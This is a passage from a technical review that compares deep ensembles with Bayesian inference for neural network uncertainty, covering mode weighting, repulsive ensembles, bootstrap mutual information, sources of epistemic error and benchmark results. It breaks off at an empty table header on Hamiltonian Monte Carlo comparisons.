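With a fixed prior the conclusion is different. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive ensembles and Bayesian methods from a single objective. For a distribution Q over weights, they minimise

(average of the loss over Q) + λ · D(Q, P)

where P is a reference distribution, D measures how far Q lies from P, and λ sets how much that distance counts. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the training data, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 1, the minimum is the Bayesian posterior with prior P. Instead of restricting Q to a simple family, as variational inference does, one can let the whole distribution move downhill and simulate this with a set of networks that each follow an equation of motion.

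Setting λ to zero removes the prior. Each network then follows ordinary gradient descent without influencing the others, so the simulation is a deep ensemble. Wild and colleagues prove that, when the loss has separate minima, the probability that a member reaches a given minimum equals the share of the starting distribution that lies in that minimum's basin. This probability doesn't depend on how low the minimum is. They conclude that a plain ensemble isn't Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see no contradiction with their own theorem, since Wild and colleagues fix the prior in advance.

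When λ is above zero and the divergence is Kullback–Leibler, each network receives random noise at every step as well as a pull from the prior. If training ran forever, every member would become a posterior sample. In practice, these changes made no consistent difference. On eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the lowest NLL on three, the noisy version on three, and a version with both noise and repulsion between members on two.

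Wild and colleagues explain this with a one-dimensional loss that has 2,000 minima. They ran all three methods with 20 members from the same starting points. Each member fell into the same minimum under all three methods, and 16 of the 20 shared theirs with no other member. The noise moved members around inside a minimum but rarely out of it. A guarantee that holds with unlimited time and members therefore has little bearing on five networks trained for a few hours. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for forecasting El Niño, likewise suggests that principled variants fail to beat naive ensembles because deep networks have so many modes to explore.

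### What a posterior has and a plain ensemble lacks

A posterior starts from a stated prior. Wilson and Izmailov argue that ensembles have one, because penalizing large weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. But Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained their networks by maximum likelihood and mentioned adding a prior only as a possible extension. Even with a penalty, the prior influences where the posterior's peaks lie but not how widely the members spread around them.

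A posterior also weights each mode by its probability. Suppose one of two modes holds 90% of the posterior mass but attracts only half of the starting points. A large ensemble gives it a weight of 50%, by the theorem of Wild and colleagues. If networks in this mode predict 90% for some class and networks in the other predict 10%, the posterior predictive is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, while the ensemble predicts 50%. The variance of the members' predictions is 0.16, compared with 0.058 under the posterior. The ensemble can also understate the variance. If the modes have equal posterior mass and one attracts 90% of the starting points, the ensemble's variance is 0.058 and the posterior's is 0.16.

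Statisticians have the same problem with sampling methods whose chains get stuck in different modes. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, warn that weighting the chains equally is convenient but not justified in general, and that the result can depend strongly on the starting points. The correct weights are hard to compute because they require integrating the posterior over each mode.

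Wilson and Izmailov expect weighting the networks nearly equally to be right, since separate training runs reach similar losses and the posterior should have a similar shape around each solution. In large models, though, the losses and shapes must be extremely similar for this to hold. The log-likelihood is a sum over the training set, so if two networks' average losses on 50,000 images differ by 0.0001, the totals differ by 5 and the likelihoods by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Small differences in shape matter just as much. A mode that is 0.01% wider than another in each of 100,000 directions has about 22,000 times the volume.

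Measurements favour the ensemble more than these calculations suggest. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how often training finds a given function and compared that frequency with the function's posterior probability, taking the distribution of random starting weights as the prior. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times to separate odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They defined a function as one way of labelling 100 test images, which gives about 10³⁰ possible functions. They estimated the posterior with a million draws from the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network.

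A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and they were the same functions. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. This agreement is remarkable when the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but it is too loose to settle the question of weights, because 50% in place of 10% is also within a factor of ten. The test images were of the same kind as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agreement extends to unfamiliar inputs, where networks differ most. Mingard and colleagues describe the posterior as the main influence on what training finds, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size and the optimiser.

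Plain ensembles also leave out the spread within each mode, which is easiest to see in a model with only one mode. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and the model's only parameter is the probability of heads. Every training run finds the maximum-likelihood value, 0.7, so the ensemble's spread is zero. With a uniform prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, that standard deviation falls to 0.014, but the ensemble's spread is still zero. Wilson and Izmailov agree that an ensemble is often a silly approximation when the posterior has one mode, but they consider this irrelevant to neural networks, which have more modes than anyone will ever sample.

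The missing spread may have only a modest effect on predictions. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studied networks that learn from many simulated datasets to make predictions for a new dataset in one pass. On datasets of the sizes seen in training, plain ensembles improved the log predictive density by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member. Sampling around each member could capture some of the remaining uncertainty, but the plain ensemble achieved most of the attainable gain with the same compute at prediction time.

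Finally, Bayesian inference has a rule for new data. The posterior from the first dataset becomes the prior for the second, which gives the same result as using both datasets at once. An ensemble has no such rule, so a user can retrain the members from scratch or continue training them, and these may leave different amounts of disagreement among them. Reweighting the existing members by how well they predict the new data would follow Bayes' rule under the learned prior of Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, but it can only shift probability among functions the ensemble already contains. If all five members had learned the counting rule, a label showing that ")(" is invalid would contradict every member, and there would be no other function to shift probability to.

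### Members that repel each other

Randomised priors supply some of what is missing by giving each member its own draw from a prior. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, take a different approach and train the members together, with a term that pushes them apart. At each step, member i moves by a small multiple of

∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

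Both gradients are with respect to wᵢ, and k is a kernel that is large when two members are close together. The first term moves the member towards higher posterior density, as in ordinary training with a prior. The second moves it away from nearby members.

This targets the posterior because it approximates the fastest way to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ρ, the density of the members in weight space, to the posterior. The fastest way is to move each member along ∇ log p(w | D) − ∇ log ρ(w). If the posterior is a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the first term is −w. Once the members also follow a standard Gaussian, the second term is +w, so the two cancel and the members keep their spread. Without the second term, every member would move to the peak at zero. Since ρ is unknown, D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it by placing a small bump k at every member, and the gradient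 of the log of this estimate is the fraction in the formula. The estimate becomes exact only as the number of members goes to infinity, so the proof doesn't cover an ensemble of practical size.

Repulsion between weights has another weakness. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function, but their weights can be too far apart to repel each other. A second version therefore applies the repulsion to the networks' outputs on a batch of training inputs. On a small regression problem, this version's uncertainty in the gap between two clusters of data was close to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while plain ensembles and repulsion between weights both showed too little.

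The results on images were mixed. The table compares plain ensembles with the two versions. Its last two columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, one using the entropy of the averaged prediction and the other using the members' disagreement. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits for the networks trained on clothing images and house numbers for the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

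| Training images | Ensemble | Accuracy | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Plain | 91.1% | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| Clothing | Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Clothing | Repulsion between outputs | 91.3% | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 85.6% | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between outputs | 84.9% | 0.791 | 0.758 |

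Repulsion between outputs made disagreement a better signal on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy and made entropy a worse signal, and the plain ensemble's entropy remained the best detector overall. The ensemble with repulsion has a stronger claim to being Bayesian, but it didn't give reliably better uncertainty estimates.

### Crude approximations and wrong models

Many of these objections also apply to methods that everyone calls Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov note that the Laplace approximation and nearly all variational methods also fail to converge to the posterior, however many samples are drawn. Sampling methods that use small batches of data can be biased, and in practice they supply only a handful of samples. The priors are often no better founded. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned that the quality of a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty estimates depends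 on whether its prior is right, and that priors chosen for convenience can give unreasonable estimates.

This is a good reason not to treat the label "Bayesian" as a mark of quality, but it doesn't make the ensemble's spread correct. A variational approximation has a stated target, so one can ask how far it is from that target. For a plain ensemble, that question has no answer until someone chooses a prior, and the answer will depend on the choice. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly describe the Bayesian interpretation as an argument that still lacks the formal justification of traditional methods.

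Good predictive scores don't show that an ensemble performs Bayesian inference, because averaging improves them whether or not the members resemble posterior samples. As *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* explains, common proper scores are convex, so the loss of the averaged prediction is never worse than the members' average loss. For example, if any two models, however they were obtained, give the correct class probabilities of 90% and 10%, their NLLs are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. The averaged prediction of 50% has an NLL of 0.69.

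Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had a further reason for calling their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when none of them is true. They drew on Minka's *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002), which gives an example with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and each candidate model uses only one circle. An equal vote of the three models classifies every point correctly. As data accumulates, Bayesian averaging moves all its weight to the model with the lowest error rate, even if the rates are 19.99% and 20%, so its predictions get worse.

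Wilson and Izmailov answer that a deep ensemble doesn't combine models in this sense. As the data grows and the posterior narrows to a single function, the members should converge on that function too. This holds if the data singles out one function and every training run finds it. If the architecture can't represent the truth and training can reach several good solutions, the ensemble keeps them all, while the posterior still concentrates on the best of them.

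Yao and colleagues give an example in which the difference is large. They drew 100 points with equal probability from two heavy-tailed distributions, centred at 10 and −10, and fitted a model with a single centre. The likelihood had a peak near each true centre, but the posterior put almost all its mass on the right-hand peak, so its predictions described only half of the data. Their alternative, stacking, weights the peaks to best predict held-out points, and it gave the right-hand peak a weight of 0.52. An ensemble with starting points spread evenly on both sides would also weight the peaks about equally, and would predict far better than exact Bayesian inference here because its weights do not depend on the posterior.

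## Simulations and resampling studies of what seed disagreement leaves out

Users of an ensemble need to know how many of the possible sources of error in its predictions show up as disagreement among its members. Researchers can study this by simulation, without a prior. They choose the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, draw as many training sets as they need, and measure how much the predictions vary and how far they are from the truth.

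### Four parts of epistemic uncertainty

In the position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2026), Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman separate the reasons why a prediction can be wrong even when the outcome has no noise. There are four main ones:

- Procedural uncertainty: a different random seed would have given a different network.
- Data uncertainty: a different training set from the same source would have given a different network.
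- Bias: the average prediction over all seeds and training sets differs from the truth. The architecture may be unable to represent the truth, or limited data and regularisation (such as stopping training early) may pull every network in the same wrong direction.
- Distribution shift: the inputs, or their relationship to the outcomes, change after training.

Let f be the prediction at one input, which depends on the training set D and the seed s. The law of total variance splits its variance into the first two parts:

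Var(f) = E_D[Var_s(f | D)] + Var_D(E_s[f | D])

The first term is the variance across seeds for a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. The second is the variance across training sets of the prediction averaged over seeds. An ensemble is trained on only one training set, so its spread estimates Var_s(f | D) for that set and contains no information about the second term.

Suppose the true value at some input is 3.5 and only two training sets, A and B, are possible, each with two possible seeds. Networks trained on A predict 2.0 and 2.4, and networks trained on B predict 3.0 and 3.4. The variance across seeds is 0.04 for either set. The average predictions for the two sets are 2.2 and 3.2, so the variance across training sets is 0.25. The overall average is 2.7, so the bias is −0.8 and its square is 0.64. The average squared error of a single network is the sum of the two variances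 and the squared bias, 0.93. A user who has only training set A would measure only the seed variance of 0.04.

This sum leaves out distribution shift because the calculation holds the true value fixed. If the true value later moved to 4.5, the average squared error would rise to 3.53, but the predictions, and so their disagreement, would stay the same. A shift that only moves the inputs to a less familiar region is easier to notice because seeds often disagree more there.

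A Bayesian could object that training sets nobody drew are irrelevant, because a posterior depends only on the observed data. In infinitely wide networks that train only their last layer, the variance across seeds does equal the whole posterior variance, even though every member has the same data. This requires the starting functions to be draws from the prior and training to update them correctly, which ordinary training doesn't generally do.

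### Estimating mutual information with the bootstrap

The bootstrap connects the two views because its spread approaches that of the posterior with enough data. Jain and Bates use this connection in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, where they give every training example a random weight, train a network with a new seed to minimise the weighted loss, and repeat this B times. They then apply the usual mutual information formula to the B predictions. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, so every example keeps some weight, whereas the classic bootstrap omits some examples from each sample.

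In the coin example, every member of a plain ensemble trained on 7 heads in 10 tosses gives the same estimate, 0.7. The method reweights the tosses, which makes the estimates vary with a standard deviation of 0.138, close to the posterior's 0.131 under a uniform prior. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, both standard deviations are 0.014.

Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as the dataset grows. The proof first expands the entropy around the average prediction. When the predictions vary only slightly, the mutual information in natural units is approximately

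½ Σₖ Var(pₖ) / p̄ₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and p̄ₖ is its average. The two methods therefore agree if they give the same means and variances. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that, under certain conditions, the posterior over the parameters approaches a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information divided by the number of examples, n. (The Fisher information measures how sharply one observation distinguishes nearby parameter values.) The bootstrap estimates approach a Gaussian with the same covariance, so both versions of the mutual information fall in proportion to 1/n and have the same leading term.

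Dividing by p̄ₖ gives the same variance more weight when a class probability is close to 0 or 1. Wimmer and colleagues consider this a defect of mutual information, but Jain and Bates consider it sensible, because a model that is still uncertain about a nearly certain outcome has something to learn.

### Splitting the estimate into seeds and resampling

To separate the effect of the seed from that of the data, Jain and Bates trained several seeds on each reweighted dataset. The bootstrap estimate is then the sum of two parts:

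- Resampling part: the entropy of the average over all networks, minus the average entropy of the seed-averaged predictions for each dataset.
- Seed part: for each dataset, the entropy of the seed-averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks, averaged over datasets.

The seed part has the same formula as the mutual information of a deep ensemble, except that a deep ensemble weights all examples equally.

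They compared these quantities on four tasks. For two, they trained networks from scratch on photographs, reducing the ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. ISIC has only 900 training images of skin lesions, so they trained a small network on features from an existing model. For AG News, a set of 120,000 news articles, they fine-tuned a small pretrained language model. They used ten reweighted datasets with ten seeds each, except on ImageNet, where they used four datasets with four seeds each. The first two columns of numbers are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs.

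| Task | Ensemble's estimate relative to seed part | Resampling part relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble's estimate with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| ISIC | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| AG News | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger than the resampling part on every task, and the ensemble's estimate was close to the seed part in both size and ranking. If the slopes are treated as typical ratios, the ensemble's estimate was 78% of the full bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10, 61% on ImageNet, 54% on ISIC and 62% on AG News.

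These figures probably overstate the resampling part. An average over ten seeds still has a tenth of the seed variance, and the calculation counts this remainder as variation between datasets. When predictions differ only slightly, the remainder adds about 1/B to the ratio of the resampling part to the seed part. Subtracting 1/B gives ratios of about 0.11 for CIFAR-10, 0.25 for ImageNet, 0.45 for ISIC and 0.32 for AG News.

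The link from the bootstrap to the Bayesian quantity is weaker because the theorem assumes that the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, and that the parameters are identifiable, meaning that no other setting does. Jain and Bates say both assumptions can appear tenuous for deep networks. Identifiability fails because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

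The large seed part is evidence that the theorem's conditions don't hold. If a single setting of the weights were best and every run found it, all seeds would give the same predictions and the seed part would be zero. This happens with logistic regression, the model that Jain and Bates use to illustrate the close match between bootstrap and posterior. All its epistemic uncertainty comes from the resampling part, which a deep ensemble misses entirely. The experiments show that an ensemble recovers most of a bootstrap estimate for real networks, but they don't establish that it recovers most of the Bayesian mutual information.

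### A curve with a known answer

Jiménez and colleagues tested ensembles on data from a known curve with known noise:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance x⁴

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven oscillations and has almost no noise. Beyond 0.4 it is smooth, but the noise grows. Only about 18% of the training points fall in the difficult oscillating region, so a training set of 100 has two or three points for each oscillation.

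As a reference, they drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. The variance of these 200 predictions includes both procedural and data uncertainty. They compared it with the variance from a deep ensemble of ten members and from a bootstrapped ensemble, in which each member trained on a random 60% of the data. The table gives averages over test inputs.

| | 100 training points | 500 training points |
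|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The deep ensemble's variance estimate was 17% of the reference variance with 100 points and 31% with 500. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to data uncertainty, but this can't be the whole explanation, because they also report that procedural uncertainty exceeded data uncertainty at almost every input. If that holds for the averages too, the seeds account for at least 0.020 of the 0.041 reference variance with 100 points, and the ensemble's estimate was only about a third of that. The ensemble's members may have trained for fewer passes through the data than the reference networks, which could have left them smoother and more alike. The ensemble's estimate also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.011.

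Other methods also missed the reference value, in both directions. With 100 points, Monte Carlo dropout gave a variance of 0.009, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 2.1, and the Laplace approximation gave 4.2. The last two estimates reflect a poor fit to the curve, so a larger estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

### How bias becomes noise

The second failure on this curve involves the variance that each network learns to predict, which training pulls towards the average squared error around an input. If the true mean is f(x), the network's mean is f̂(x) and the noise variance is σ²(x), that average is

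σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

The network therefore learns a variance equal to the noise variance plus its own squared error. At x = 0.2, the true noise variance is 0.0016. A network whose mean is off by 0.5 there would learn a variance of about 0.25, more than 150 times the true value.

This happened in the oscillating region. The networks smoothed over the oscillations in similar ways, so they agreed and the ensemble's epistemic estimate was low. The points still scattered around the smoothed curve, and the networks learned this scatter as noise. Going from 100 points to 500 made the networks agree more closely but didn't correct the error in this region. Reweighting the training points, as Seitzer and colleagues proposed, can help the mean fit better, but the variance output still includes any remaining error.

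The total uncertainty can still be reasonable when this happens, because the error is counted as aleatoric instead of epistemic. But the split can mislead a user who acts on it. High aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty suggest that more data would not help, yet in the oscillating region the networks need more data and enough training to fit it. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately on held-out data. Held-out errors show that predictions are poor, but distinguishing bias from noise also requires repeated outcomes at the same input or a better model for comparison.

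### How much the omission matters

The synthetic curve is deliberately difficult. Jiménez and colleagues also used records of New York taxi trips, training networks to predict the logarithm of each trip's duration. They split 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. They compared these 500 networks with a deep ensemble trained on a dataset the same size as one of the 100.

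The total variance across the 500 networks was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seeds. The deep ensemble's variance was 0.0083, or 86% of the seed part and 64% of the total. These fractions are close to those that Jain and Bates found for classifiers, so the two papers' results are consistent on the mechanism and, outside the synthetic curve, roughly on the amount. The data appear to account for the remaining 0.0033, but this figure is inflated because averages over five seeds retain a fifth of the seed variance, about 0.0019. More than half of the apparent data part may therefore be leftover seed variation.

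The papers draw different conclusions from similar numbers. Jain and Bates attribute the success of ensembles to the large share of epistemic uncertainty they capture, whereas Jiménez and colleagues stress the missing share and advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound. That advice is too strong as a rule for single inputs, because on the taxi data the ensemble's estimate was below the reference at only 70% to 80% of test inputs (the text and a figure caption give different values). With so few ensemble members, random error alone could produce many of the exceptions.

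How much the omission matters also depends on how the estimate is used. The learned noise variance for the taxi trips was 0.122, so adding the missing 0.0046 would widen a prediction interval by less than 2%. But someone using only the epistemic part to decide where to collect data would have an estimate about a third too low on average. If the shortfall were the same fraction everywhere, the estimate would still rank the inputs correctly.

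Bias is the more serious disagreement. Jain and Bates exclude it by assuming a correctly specified model and a large dataset, while Jiménez and colleagues count it as a central part of epistemic uncertainty. On the taxi data, the ensemble's learned noise differed from their best estimate of the true noise by only 0.0004 on average, although the gap was larger where the bias was high. That best estimate came from five similar networks trained on all the data, so the comparison would not reveal an error common to both.

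### The error that averaging leaves behind

Averaging the members makes it less obvious why disagreement should say anything about error. In the earlier example, the two networks trained on A predict 2.0 and 2.4 when the truth is 3.5. Their squared errors are 2.25 and 1.21, with a mean of 1.73. The averaged prediction of 2.2 has a squared error of 1.69, and the difference of 0.04 is exactly the disagreement. This holds for any ensemble:

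squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of the members

Disagreement therefore measures the part of the members' error that averaging has already removed. If the members' average error stays the same, more disagreement means a more accurate ensemble. Alamri and colleagues derive a related result for log loss, in which the members' mutual information is subtracted as a "diversity" term. They conclude that the formula alone can't show whether disagreement is a problem or a benefit.

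Seed disagreement can still indicate error because the members' average error differs between inputs. Where the data is sparse or the function is hard to learn, changing either the seed or the training set often changes the prediction. On the synthetic curve, Jiménez and colleagues found that procedural and data uncertainty were strongly correlated across inputs, which makes seed disagreement a usable proxy for data uncertainty. It is a much worse proxy for bias, which they found to be largely uncorrelated with the epistemic estimates and often larger than those estimates. In the oscillating region, for example, the members agreed closely on a wrong curve.

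The same reasoning limits Jain and Bates's suggestion that training a bigger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting data. This is plausible for the first few members, but averaging ten members leaves only a tenth of the seed variance. By the corrected ratios above, this remaining seed variance is about equal to the resampling part on CIFAR-10 and well below it on ISIC and AG News, so further members can remove little of the remaining error.

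### Giving each member different data

One remedy is to train each member with its own seed and its own resampled or reweighted dataset. The spread then includes variation from both the seed and the data, and training takes no more compute than varying the seed alone. The large grids of networks are needed only to separate the two sources.

The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In Jain and Bates's classification experiments, the full bootstrap estimate was roughly 1.3 to 1.9 times the deep ensemble's. In the regression experiments of Jiménez and colleagues, the bootstrapped ensemble's variance was slightly lower than the deep ensemble's on the synthetic curve and nearly the same on the taxi data (0.0082 against 0.0083). This is surprising, since members that train on different and smaller samples should vary more. The papers used different tasks, networks and resampling schemes, so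 it is unclear why their results differ.

Varying the data also makes the members less accurate. Even with Dirichlet weights, which keep every example, the average accuracy of a single network fell from 83% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 51% on ImageNet. Averaging over ten seeds recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10, where the ensembles reached 88% with reweighting and 89% without it. On ImageNet, with four seeds, the gap remained four points.

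Jain and Bates also tried resampling without varying the seed. They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained network's weights would change if each training example counted for more or less, to approximate the bootstrap without retraining. For a network that classified handwritten digits, 100 resamplings approximated this way gave mutual information about a tenth as large as Monte Carlo dropout did. The researchers suspect the missing seed variation explains the difference.

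Resampling can't represent cases that the training set doesn't contain. In the parentheses task, the counting rule and the nesting rule would both still fit every reweighted dataset, because none would include a string like ")(". The networks would still disagree about that string only if they happened to learn different rules.

### Training members for different shifts

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, vary how members are trained to represent distribution shift. Each member learns from a different number of examples per batch, chosen as those on which its loss is currently highest. With five members and batches of 128, the first uses the 64 hardest examples, the next three use 80, 96 and 112, and the last uses all 128. Training on the harder examples is meant to prepare a member for data in which such examples are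 more common.

They also replace mutual information with a measure based on a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions. The set contains every distribution in which each class's probability lies between the lowest and highest that any member gives it. Epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. A single member that disagrees with the rest affects this measure much more than it affects mutual information. If four members give the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.5, the credal measure is 0.53 bits and the mutual information is 0.10 bits.

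The table shows how well each combination distinguished CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, as AUROC.

| Members | Training | Measure | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ordinary | Mutual information | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.923 |
| 5 | Ordinary | Credal | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.941 |
| 5 | Hard examples | Mutual information | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| 5 | Hard examples | Credal | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.951 |
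| 20 | Ordinary | Mutual information | 0.948 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| 20 | Hard examples | Credal | 0.974 | 0.925 | 0.964 |

Five members with the new training and the credal measure did better than 20 ordinary members with mutual information on all three datasets, and the new training took only about 5% longer than ordinary training. The credal measure alone, applied to an ordinary ensemble without retraining, gave about half of the combined gain on CIFAR-100, more than half on clothing and a third on house numbers.

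The different assumed shifts probably do not explain the rest either. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much narrower range, so that the five members learned from between 115 and 128 examples per batch. The AUROC stayed at 0.914 for CIFAR-100 and 0.951 for clothing, and fell only from 0.966 to 0.961 for house numbers. They interpret this as robustness to the choice of range, but the narrower range should have hurt detection if detection depended on training the members for very different shifts. The new training also raised the average accuracy of single members from 94.3% to 95.4%, so better members may account for part of the gain.

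The improvement depended on choosing examples by their loss. The hardest examples may be mislabelled, so the researchers gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and compared the method with a version that chose examples at random. With the credal measure, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.889 using the hardest examples, 0.838 using random ones and 0.837 using ordinary training. Random variation in the data therefore added almost nothing, much as bootstrapping added nothing in the regression experiments.

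In a test with a real shift, the networks learned to recognise tumours in tissue images from three medical centres that used one make of scanner, and the researchers tested them on images from two other centres with different scanners. They discarded the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty first and measured accuracy on the rest. Averaged over all discard rates, the new method had higher accuracy than an ordinary deep ensemble, even after they adjusted for the methods' different starting accuracies. The test measures whether the most uncertain images are the most error-prone, so a method can do well on it even if its estimates are far too small.

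## Benchmark comparisons with Bayesian methods

Nobody can observe the correct epistemic uncertainty for an input, so most benchmarks use one of three substitutes: negative log-likelihood (NLL), expected calibration error (ECE), or detection tests. ECE groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Detection tests measure how well a model's uncertainty separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. NLL and ECE depend only on the ensemble's averaged prediction, so they don't measure disagreement among its members. Many detection tests also use only the confidence or entropy of that averaged prediction.

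On large classification tasks, ensembles usually beat Bayesian methods that describe a single mode by these scores, such as variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation. Methods that sample the posterior more widely tend to beat ensembles on data like the training data, but can need far more computation. On small datasets, the ranking varies by dataset. When a model predicts several outcomes jointly, a plain ensemble can be barely better than a single network.

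### The first results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the first comparisons in 2017. For regression, they trained ensembles of five small networks on ten standard datasets and compared them with published results for Monte Carlo dropout. The ensembles had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) on eight datasets and a slightly higher one on the other two, but they also had a larger root-mean-square error (RMSE) on eight of the ten. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, for example, the ensemble had an NLL of 1.38 and an RMSE of 2.09, compared with 1.99 and 1.66 for dropout.

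The researchers attribute the larger errors to training on NLL instead of squared error. The ensembles' better NLL may come partly from the variance output and not from having several networks. The published dropout results assumed the same noise level at every input, whereas each ensemble member predicted a variance for each input.

On handwritten digits and house numbers, ensembles beat Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes. When the researchers showed the digit classifiers pictures of letters, dropout still made some predictions with near-total confidence, while the ensemble's entropy rose as members were added. The researchers tested only ensembles on ImageNet because they lacked the computing power to test other methods as well. The error rate showed the same diminishing returns as the NLL. Ten members cut the error rate from 22.2% to 18.7%, and five achieved 88% of that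 reduction.

### Increasingly corrupted data

Those tests used either familiar inputs or entirely unfamiliar ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested inputs between these extremes. They trained ten-member ensembles and several alternatives on ordinary photographs, then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. One alternative was temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a constant, chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. The table gives medians over the distorted test sets.

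| Method | CIFAR-10, NLL | CIFAR-10, ECE | ImageNet, NLL | ImageNet, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 0.127 | 2.912 | 0.102 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.049 | 2.837 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.771 | 0.034 | 3.046 | 0.043 |
| Variational inference | 0.823 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 1.158 | 0.135 | 3.504 | 0.106 |
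| Ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 0.037 | 2.446 | 0.032 |

The ensemble had the lowest NLL on both datasets. Its total size doesn't seem to be the reason, since doubling the filters in a single network didn't improve that network's accuracy or calibration under medium and heavy corruption. But the ensemble's calibration also got worse as corruption increased. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets, its ECE was 0.110 or more, three times the median.

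Ensembles weren't the best method on every measure. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, variational inference had the best Brier score under heavy shift, though it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, the researchers simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical values with random ones. The ensemble had the best median NLL (0.552, against 0.577 for dropout), but its median ECE (0.100) was no better than a single network's (0.097), and dropout's was lower than both (0.085). Dropout also had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the values were random.

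The ensemble could be overconfident even where it outperformed the other methods. In a test on DNA sequences, the networks were trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested on data that also included 60 classes they had never seen. Fewer than 65% of the predictions that the ensemble made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference hard to get working on ImageNet and on text models. On the advertising data, variational inference had an NLL of 7.48, which indicates that training failed. Results like this are evidence against variational inference as a practical method, but they don't show how well the exact posterior would predict.

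### Comparison with a near-exact posterior

Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample from the posterior of a 20-layer residual network, given 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The experiment used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

A convergence check compared the variation within single chains with the variation across all three. The two nearly matched for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, but some weights clearly differed between chains. The samples are therefore a better reference for predictions than for weights.

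The distance between two methods' predictions is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over test images. If HMC gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, and an ensemble gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.10. The ensemble had 50 members. The first row gives the distance between one HMC chain and the other two, which is as close as another method could reasonably come.

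| Method | Accuracy | Distance from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images | Distance from HMC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
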